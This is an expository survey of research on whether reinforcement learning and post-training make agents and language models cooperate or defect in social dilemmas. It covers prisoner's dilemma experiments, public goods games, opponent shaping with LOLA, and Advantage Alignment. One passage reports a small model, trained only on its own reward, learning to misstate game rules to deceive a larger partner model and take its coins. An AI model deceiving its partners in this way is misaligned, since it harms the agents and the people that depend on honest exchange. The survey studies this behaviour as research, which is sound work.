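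The agents' initial policies can then determine what they learn. In one version of the stag hunt, two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 2p + 1. The gradient is proportional to 2p − 1, so it pushes an agent toward cooperation when p is above one half and toward defection when p is below it. Two agents therefore learn to cooperate if both start out cooperating more than half the time, and to defect if both start out cooperating less than half the time.

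An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) measured the cooperative basin of one stag hunt by running ordinary policy gradient from 441 evenly spaced starting points, and 27.0% of them reached cooperation. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to the cooperative equilibrium under one simple learning rule and a certain range of weights on future rewards.

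Similar results hold for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that two such learners can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. If they start by cooperating or defecting with equal probability, always defecting is the only stable end point. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of Q-learners that end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or none, depending on how fast they learn and how heavily they weight later rewards.

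Wolfe and Plotkin found cooperation among purely selfish gradient learners. They simulated 2,500 agents, each of which played every other agent one-on-one and followed the gradient of its own average payoff. The population ended up always defecting when all the agents learned at the same speed, but moved to "generous" tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, when their speeds varied widely enough.

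In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. When all agents learned at the same speed, too little reciprocity survived this phase to turn the gradient towards cooperation. When speeds varied, enough survived, because some slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal were still reciprocal when it ended. Small random changes to each update had a similar effect in a population of equally fast learners, but an isolated pair of learners with this noise still ended in mutual defection.

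### Early experiments on small networks

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners that all learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player but had difficulty against another Q-learner, partly because that opponent kept changing. The ones that did best had longer memories, kept their estimates in a table rather than a neural network, and spent more time trying random actions. Piche and colleagues cite this study as showing that small networks tend towards always defecting, a stronger claim than Sandholm and Crites make in their own summary.

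*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* studied the question in simple video games, with a separate neural network for each agent. In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. A hit earned no reward, but it let the shooter collect apples alone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more for catching it together. The larger that bonus, the more they learned to hunt as a pair.

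Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because the harder skill is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack. Training on individual reward therefore doesn't lead to defection in every environment, and what agents learn depends partly on which behaviour is easier to learn.

Foerster and colleagues trained independent learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators lose 1 point each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while its partner loses 3. Each agent had five adjustable probabilities, one for its opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round, so it could have learned tit-for-tat. The agents also put a high weight on future rewards, which favours cooperation. But across 50 training runs they averaged −1.98 per round, almost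 exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

The researchers got the same result with larger networks in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent pick up coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach, so both agents averaged zero points.

### The same test on language models

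Those networks began training with no learned behavior toward a partner. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of human writing and then post-trained, so they might keep cooperative habits. Piche and colleagues tested this with three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0. The researchers left out the game's name and called the two actions A and B, because the original was probably in the models' training data.

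In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to each agent, and the agents value at least one kind differently. Both agents see all the values and then state at the same time how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each agent receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both claim coins under the same rule as before. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the agent with the losing hand claims none, its partner gets 100. By claiming all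 ten instead, it gains 5 and its partner loses 50. A larger claim always brings more coins, so claiming everything is the dominant action in any single round. But the agents hold each role equally often on average, so they do much better over a whole game if each lets the other have the coins when the other values them more.

Piche and colleagues trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. In standard GRPO, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer is judged against their average score. Conversations between two agents soon diverge, so the researchers instead ran groups of complete games with the same hands and item values. They compared an agent's earnings in one game with the average from the other games in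 its group, so that a lucky hand didn't count as good play.

Both players in each game were copies of one model with shared parameters, but this doesn't remove the pressure to defect. In the four-agent game, if all four copies always cooperate with the same probability p, each earns 1 + p, so they all earn more when p is higher. However, independent learning credits each copy's reward only to that copy's own actions, which gives the gradient of −0.5. The update leaves out the 0.5 that each copy gains from every other copy's cooperation, which adds up to 1.5.

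Every training run ended close to the greedy payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, which were harder, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The evidence that training removed existing cooperation comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma, because some models had little cooperation to lose in the other games.

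In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for as much as possible of every item, including items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they held and then claimed every coin. Honesty did not lower their reward, because a partner that claims everything regardless does not use the information.

Lying can earn a model more reward when its partner is willing to give way. Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors so that it seemed to hold the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The researchers rewarded the small model only for the coins it won, not for lying.

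A control experiment by Piche and colleagues helps show that the reward, rather than some other feature of the set-up, caused the collapse. Their second training method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the update that takes the partner's gains into account. For the control, they set the weight of that term to zero and kept everything else the same.

| Game | Both cooperate fully | Both play greedily | Control after training |
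|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 83.45 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 29.04 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff per agent per round ended at exactly the mutual-defection payoff in all three control runs, whereas agents trained with the extra term averaged 2.96. The control agents had also practised against earlier versions of themselves, so practising against varied past opponents did not preserve cooperation either.

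The fixed length of the games can't be the whole explanation for defection, although players who know which round is last have a reason to defect from the start. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length, and agents with the extra term learned to cooperate in games of the same fixed length.

### How far the result extends

The experiments used two players, fairly small open models, and payoffs that stayed fixed throughout training. Each of these limits affects only some parts of the argument.

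The gradient for a single round favors defection in a group of any size, as long as k is less than n. With k fixed at 2, it gets steeper as the group grows. Willis and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any training. In their collective risk game, outcomes in groups with a majority of selfish strategies worsened faster as group size increased. A two-player test probably understates the problem for a large group that shares one pool.

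Training on individual reward may be less likely to produce defection in a large population whose members meet in pairs. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 1,000 agents reliably reached cooperation if its benefit was large enough relative to its cost and learning speeds varied enough. Populations of ten gave mixed results under many of the same conditions. Copies that share their parameters probably can't reach cooperation this way, because a single update changes them all at once.

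A model's size can affect how much it cooperates when training starts, although size doesn't appear in the gradient. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models without training them further. Models with 32 billion parameters or more kept cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but every pairing of one of these models with an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed into mutual defection. Letting the models reason step by step weakened both effects.

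More capable models also differ in how closely they follow their own payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* gave agents a choice between earning a small reward and paying to uncover a safety fact that only another agent needed. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when the cost was slightly below its own share of the benefit and never paid when the cost was slightly above it. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of cases where paying lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

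These models had instructions but no training on the game, so the results are little evidence of how individual reward would change them. A model that cooperates almost every time would have few chances to discover that defecting earns more reward, which should slow its decline. The gradient would still push it toward defection, and the small models in the prisoner's dilemma had also started out partly cooperative. Experiments would be needed to measure how quickly a strongly cooperative frontier model would change, and the rate may also depend on how much of its training consists of other tasks.

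Whether training leads to cooperation depends mostly on the payoffs. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that almost no starting strategies led to cooperation when mutual cooperation earned no more reward than taking turns exploiting each other. More of them did as the reward for mutual cooperation rose. Near the boundary between starting strategies that led to cooperation and those that didn't, small differences were enough to change the outcome.

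Even the single-round result reverses if the payoffs change enough. Suppose an operator of the four-agent game detected each defection and fined the defector 0.6. The derivative would rise from −0.5 to +0.1, and the same training on individual reward would push all four agents towards cooperation.

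## How general post-training changes cooperation between copies of a model

General post-training involves no payoff from a shared game, so the gradient argument about individual reward doesn't apply to it directly. The most systematic evidence of its effect on cooperation comes from CoopShift. For each of seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues compared the pretrained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further preference or reward optimisation. In the 200-round matches between copies, the prompt said that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the aim was to earn points over the long run, and it asked for a short rationale before each choice. The copies could see the last two rounds in some matches and the last forty in others.

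Showing models a record of forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation, averaged over the six two-choice games, by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward optimisation. Cooperation fell in all seven families at both post-trained stages, but in five families the base model cooperated slightly more with the longer record.

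Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 7 of the 10 points separating the base models from the final versions. The remaining 3 points could be chance, given how much the model families varied. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and receives no reward, so pressure to maximise a score during reinforcement learning can't be the main reason for the effect.

### What the averages hide

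The families behaved differently in the public goods game. The table gives the percentage of choices that were contributions when agents could see forty rounds and each contributed unit returned 0.5 to every member. An agent then loses 0.5 for each unit it contributes, as in the four-agent game, although the study used groups of three and five.

| Model family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward optimisation |
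|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100.0 | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.9 | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama/Tülu | 98.5 | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48.8 | 51.8 | 90.2 |
| InternLM2 | 35.3 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Nemotron | 14.7 | 45.2 | 32.4 |
| OLMo | 3.3 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Average | 57.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

If all agents in the four-agent game contributed at the 57.1% rate in the average row, each would earn 1 + 0.571, or about 1.57 a round. At the average rate after supervised fine-tuning, each would earn 1.35, so each would lose more than a third of what cooperation had added.

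The fall in the average contribution rate after supervised fine-tuning comes entirely from SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama/Tülu. In the other four families, the average rose by about 9 points, mostly because of Nemotron.

It's doubtful that the base models in those three families were really cooperative. They contributed 98% to 100% of the time, and halving the return on a contribution from 0.8 to 0.4 changed their rates by less than half a percentage point. SmolLM2's base model was also tested on the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one. The lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher one pays a penalty, so each player has a reason to undercut the other, and high claims are the cooperative choice. The model made nearly the lowest possible claims. A bias toward one answer, such as the first one listed, could produce both results.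 Mistral/Zephyr's base model contributed about 48% of the time at every return, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

When the return dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the average contribution rate fell from 43% to 34% in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, but only from 60% to 57% in base models. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from fine-tuned models responding more to the game's payoffs.

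The same problem affects the history result, because a model that always gives one answer can't respond to a longer record. Cooperation in SmolLM2's base model changed by less than 0.1 points with the longer record. The results for OLMo and Nemotron are more informative because their base models did react to costs in at least one game. Both volunteered less as the cost rose in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. The longer record raised cooperation by about 2 points in OLMo's base model but lowered it by 13.5 points after supervised fine-tuning. For Nemotron, the drop grew from 6 points to 11 and then to 20. InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern, with a drop of 7.6 points followed by drops of less than 3.

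Testing single decisions can give the wrong impression of how the last stage of training affects cooperation. In a one-off public goods decision, the versions after preference or reward optimisation contributed 8.6 points more often than the supervised versions, but over 200 rounds they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, the comparison shifted in the same direction in all seven families.

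Later training can also restore cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested seven versions of Nemotron on five games in which every player has the same choices. When it could see forty past rounds, the base model cooperated 46% of the time, and this fell to 39% after reinforcement learning on human preferences. Cooperation rose to 53% after the next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints in its instructions, though this was still 11 percentage points lower than with a shorter record. But the model also became much less responsive to payoffs, so it may have become more cooperative without weighing them more carefully.

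### Why a longer record can lower cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that language models often cooperate less when they can see further back. In theory, a longer record should make cooperation easier, because agents can reward and punish each other more reliably. They ran seven models in four games for up to 500 rounds and varied the visible record from 0 to 80 rounds. Copies of a model that could see no history mostly defected. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see a few rounds. As the record grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten.

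Cooperation sometimes fell sharply. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see eighty.

One possible reason is that a longer record keeps mistakes visible for longer. Suppose four agents try to cooperate, but each defects by accident 1% of the time. There is a 92% chance that all eight choices in the last two rounds were cooperative, but only a 20% chance that all 160 choices in the last forty rounds were. Agents that retaliate whenever they see a defection are therefore much more likely to retaliate if they see forty rounds instead of two. With the longer record, each retaliation also stays visible for another forty rounds.

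To check whether the contents of the record or its length caused the fall in cooperation, the researchers kept eighty rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested this way. They also paired an agent that could see two rounds with one that could see eighty. The agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout.

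The researchers argue that models become less cooperative when they stop reasoning about the future. In word counts of the models' written reasoning, forward-looking language was more common in the combinations that stayed cooperative. With longer records, words about trust and sustaining cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With eighty rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. But 98% of the selected training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned just to cooperate. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the memory curse. It does not show that forward-looking reasoning was the cause.

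Asking models to reason before answering often reduced cooperation further. In the game that most strained its cooperation, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it only stated its choice, but 7% of the time when it reasoned first. This was the largest gap among the models, so it isn't a good guide to the typical size of the effect. But it shows that reasoning can lead a model to abandon a cooperative first answer.

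### Whether reasoning models are less cooperative

Reasoning models are trained further, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6. Agents could join a group whose members could punish and reward each other, or one whose members could not. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from them, while rewarding someone cost 1 token and gave them 1.

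| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding rate | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model, and none of the four free-rode, which here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. In the sanctioning group, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and no one used sanctions, and 40 if everyone free-rode.

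The o3-mini results complicate the idea that more reasoning produces less cooperation. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less, and at high effort it earned less than a group of pure free-riders would have. It also used punishment more often relative to reward, which lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. The two kinds of model clearly differed, but the study doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because their other training also differed.

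Newer results make reasoning look less important. Tewolde and colleagues found that two newer models without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off and Qwen3-30B, defected in single-round dilemmas just as reasoning models did. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, though it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The difference between ordinary and reasoning models in 2025 may partly reflect older versus newer training.

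*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 was at 48%. Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

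The study also included pairs that differed mainly in whether the model reasoned at length first. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time in its two modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended reasoning and 28.5% without. These pairs are better evidence about reasoning than comparisons between different models, and they show almost no effect. The comparison between developers is less even, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played each other. But that difference can't explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 2% of the time after an opponent had cooperated, and Claude Opus 4.6, which did so 93% of the time.

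Results from Nemotron's later training stages support the same conclusion. Its cooperation with forty visible rounds stayed between 52% and 54% through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and software repair, the kind of training that produces reasoning models.

Reasoning models may still be better at recognizing which action the payoffs favor. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost uniformly, while older models without reasoning were less consistent, which suggests that the older models sometimes misjudged the payoffs. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models cooperated to the end and others defected in the last round. De Melo and colleagues note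 that the two generations differ in training data, scale and safety tuning as well as reasoning.

### Lessons from games that reward defection

Experience of social dilemmas can also make models less cooperative without changing their weights. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four different models play a sequence of games, starting with a three-round prisoner's dilemma and ending with a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote strategic advice, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next stage.

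Groups that played the full sequence of games with strategic advice earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups that played only that game. When the researchers replaced the advice with neutral remarks, such as a reminder to consider the options carefully, groups that played the same sequence earned 251.1. The drop in earnings therefore came from the advice rather than the sequence of games. Agents that had received the strategic advice expected betrayal because of earlier games in 62% of the coded passages from their reasoning, compared with fewer than 5% for agents that had received neutral remarks.

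Defection was a reasonable choice in the short early games, and the advice carried it over to a longer game with punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". The reported cooperation rate was 0% with either kind of advice, so the experiment is better evidence of lower payoffs than of less cooperation. Because the advice was only in the prompt, deleting it would remove its effect. Fine-tuning on the same advice might make the pessimism last, but the researchers didn't test that.

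### Payoffs, instructions or imitation

Post-training might make a model better at calculating payoffs, change how it reads a prompt, or give it new behaviour to imitate.

If better calculation explains the change, post-trained models should respond more to costs and to whether there will be another round. They did respond more to costs. To test the second effect, Liu and colleagues in *CoopShift* gave every version identical records of past play and said either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a resource-sharing game, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 points after supervised fine-tuning and 25 points after preference or reward optimisation. This looks like a growing ability to plan ahead.

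In the public goods game, however, the same change in instructions made almost no difference on average. Showing past rounds also lowered contributions in the announced final round, by about 16 points for the supervised versions and 12 for the final versions, although the drop for the final versions varied widely between families. A player who cares only about its payoff would ignore past rounds in the final one, because withholding earns 1 − k/n more whatever happened before. Payoff calculation can therefore explain only part of the behaviour.

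How models read instructions probably matters too. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and nearly all of them defected. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal, and the ordinary models contributed most of their tokens. The games and models differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a change in wording in *SODE*. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across rounds made several small reasoning models cooperate more with partners who cooperated. These models could reciprocate but had apparently treated each round as a separate problem. Nemotron's rise in cooperation after instruction-following training is hard to reconcile with the idea that obeying prompts more closely always leads to defection.

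A model may be imitating the pattern in its prompt, so that a record full of defections leads to more defection. The results with invented cooperative records fit this account, but they also fit ordinary reciprocity, since a tit-for-tat player would cooperate after seeing such records. If models were imitating the record, base models should be the most sensitive to it, because they are trained only to continue text. They were the least sensitive in CoopShift, which is evidence against imitation, but several base models appeared to give fixed answers, and this weakens that evidence.

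Supervised fine-tuning may instead teach a style of reasoning through its examples. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that modern models defect even without reasoning because developers train them on reasoning written by earlier models. This would fit the timing in CoopShift, where most of the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning. A model could learn to calculate its own gain by copying examples, without ever getting a reward for defecting.

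Comparing released versions shows when a change appeared but not which part of the training caused it, because data and methods changed together between stages. SmolLM2's supervised version also lists a different parent from the base model used in the CoopShift comparison, so some of that family's difference may come from before post-training. A controlled experiment would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with answers that include self-interested calculation and one with answers that don't, and then have both play the same games.

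## Training agents to reciprocate and to shape each other's learning

An agent that maximises only its own reward will learn to cooperate if its partner reciprocates strongly enough. Independent learning rarely produces such partners, because it doesn't reward an agent for how its reciprocity changes what others learn. Several newer methods keep each agent's selfish reward but change the training so that agents learn to reciprocate.

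### Looking ahead to the partner's next update

Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how one's own actions change what other agents learn. It began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in the paper that showed independent learners ending up in mutual defection. An independent learner improves its payoff against its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent improves its payoff against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step:

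$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first two terms on the right make up the independent learner's update. In the extra term, η is the size of the step agent 1 expects its partner to take. The first gradient measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when the partner's policy changes. The double gradient measures how agent 1's own policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

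LOLA's extra term is zero in a single round of the four-agent game because each agent's gradient is −0.5 whatever the others do. No agent can influence another's learning, so LOLA agents would defect just as independent learners do.

In a repeated game, an agent can influence its partner's learning by reciprocating. Suppose that cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 2. Agent 2 cooperates in half of all rounds, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 cooperates at a base rate q₁, plus its reciprocity r₁ for every unit of agent 2's cooperation. Each unit of r₁ lowers agent 1's payoff by half a point and each unit of q₁ lowers it by 1 point, so an independent learner reduces both.

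Agent 2's payoff, however, changes by 2r₁ − 1 for each unit of extra cooperation, so agent 1 makes cooperation more attractive to agent 2 by raising r₁ but not by raising q₁. If r₁ starts at zero, LOLA's extra term adds 2 × 2 × η to the gradient on r₁, which becomes −0.5 + 4η. If η is above one eighth, this gradient is positive while the gradient on q₁ is still −1, so agent 1 learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. Once r₁ is above one half, agent 2 increases its own payoff by cooperating more, so it learns to cooperate.

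Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for two independent learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat without being told to look for it.

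An independent learner would also gain by switching to LOLA. It averaged −1.54 against a LOLA agent, which averaged −1.28, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each in the same test. An agent that looked one level further ahead, assuming its partner used LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did.

LOLA is impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues note that the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is about 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. LOLA also needs the partner's parameters. When Foerster and colleagues estimated these from the partner's behaviour in the Coin Game, the share of coins that agents took in their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%.

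### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, achieved a similar effect with less computation. They assume that an agent's partner chooses actions more often when it expects more reward from them. The agent can then influence its partner by changing the rewards for the partner's actions, without simulating a learning step.

The method changes only the credit that training gives to each action. In a policy gradient, this credit is often the advantage, meaning how much better things went than the agent would normally expect from that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

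$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

The first term is the ordinary advantage. The sum covers agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent rounds because the discount factor γ is below 1. It is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for agent 1 and negative if it has gone badly. A² is the partner's advantage in the current round, which shows whether the partner is doing better or worse than expected. β sets the strength of the extra term, and when β is zero the method becomes independent learning.

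The extra term has the same sign as the product of the past sum and the partner's advantage. If the past sum is positive, meaning things have gone well for agent 1, actions that help the partner get extra credit and actions that hurt it lose credit. If the past sum is negative, these effects reverse.

In this example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Both expect 2.25 per round, the average of the four payoffs, and ignore later rounds. β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Agent 1 has cooperated for two rounds, and its partner cooperates in round three. The table gives agent 1's credit for each action, with the ordinary advantage first and the extra term second.

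| Partner's last two moves | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated twice | 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62 | 2.75 − 2.60 = 0.15 |
| Defected twice | 0.75 − 2.60 = −1.85 | 2.75 + 7.79 = 10.54 |

Training makes the action with the higher credit more likely. Without the extra term, defection would have the higher credit in both rows, at 2.75 against 0.75 for cooperation. With the term, agent 1 learns to cooperate with a partner that has been cooperating and to defect against one that has been defecting. The ranking of the two actions is the same if the partner defects in round three.

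The extra term is zero in the first round because there are no earlier rounds to sum over. The first move therefore depends on the ordinary advantage, which in real training includes rewards from later rounds. Cooperating in the first round becomes worthwhile once the partner has learned to reciprocate.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, with a product of the two agents' advantages, and that their method preserves Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies from which no agent gains by changing alone. The method therefore doesn't disturb cooperation that is already stable. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the method doesn't move two agents away from it once they have fully settled into it.

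### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the same three games in which independent learning had produced greedy play. They trained with eight random seeds per game, then paired the trained agents with cooperative and greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a partner that always defected, they lost only the first round.

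The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. The first number in each pair belongs to the agent named first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two aligned agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Aligned agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
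| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Full cooperation yields 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split, so aligned agents got most of the benefit of cooperating. Greedy partners gained very little from aligned agents but much more from unconditional cooperators.

Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model detailed instructions to play tit-for-tat. It did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other two games its cooperation was less robust than that of the trained agents.

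Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which affects the averages. If those runs earned exactly the greedy payoff in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 when playing themselves, close to the payoff for full cooperation. The failed runs may also explain why aligned agents appear to exploit cooperators in that game. If the two failed agents took as much from cooperators as greedy agents do, the other six earned about 43 and their cooperative partners about 44. By the same calculation, the successful agents in Split No-Comm still earned more than their cooperative partners, about 131 to 114.

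The failed runs seem to have had a technical problem as well as a strategic one. Piche and colleagues report that the probabilities the training code used drifted from those the model had assigned when generating its answers. The updates became poor, the model's language deteriorated, and it often failed to follow the required format.

Dropping the extra term made agents greedy in every game. The researchers also removed two other parts of the method, one at a time, with three runs for each version. In normal training, agents play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. When agents played only their current selves, the average payoff in Split No-Comm fell to 82.7, the greedy level, but results in the other two games changed little. Removing the comparison with games that had the same hands and item values left agents at 27.0, also about the greedy level, in Trust-and-Split,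 where luck with the hands matters a lot. This change had little effect in the other games.

The strength of the extra term, β, also needed tuning. Piche and colleagues set it to 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, agents return to greedy play. If it is too large, they can learn to do badly on purpose, because the extra term rewards the positive product of two negative advantages.

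When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the prompt and settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down. After about 400 steps, the model's choices became much more random and its answers lost their required format. The researchers didn't retune the settings for Olmo, so the method may still work on it, but developers can't yet count on the same prompt and settings working across different models.

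### Training a partner against a frozen agent

The averages above come from partners whose strategies were fixed in advance. A harder test is to train a new partner against a frozen agent. Piche and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model, which learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split.

GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic of the split rather than about whether its partner might be lying. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a learner began to exploit that model after about 150 steps. Both frozen models ran at low reasoning effort and might have resisted better with more.

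A learner trained on individual reward had learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, but the same kind of learner, with the same reward, learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The frozen agent claimed more coins after its partner played greedily and went back to sharing when its partner did, so the learner earned more by sharing.

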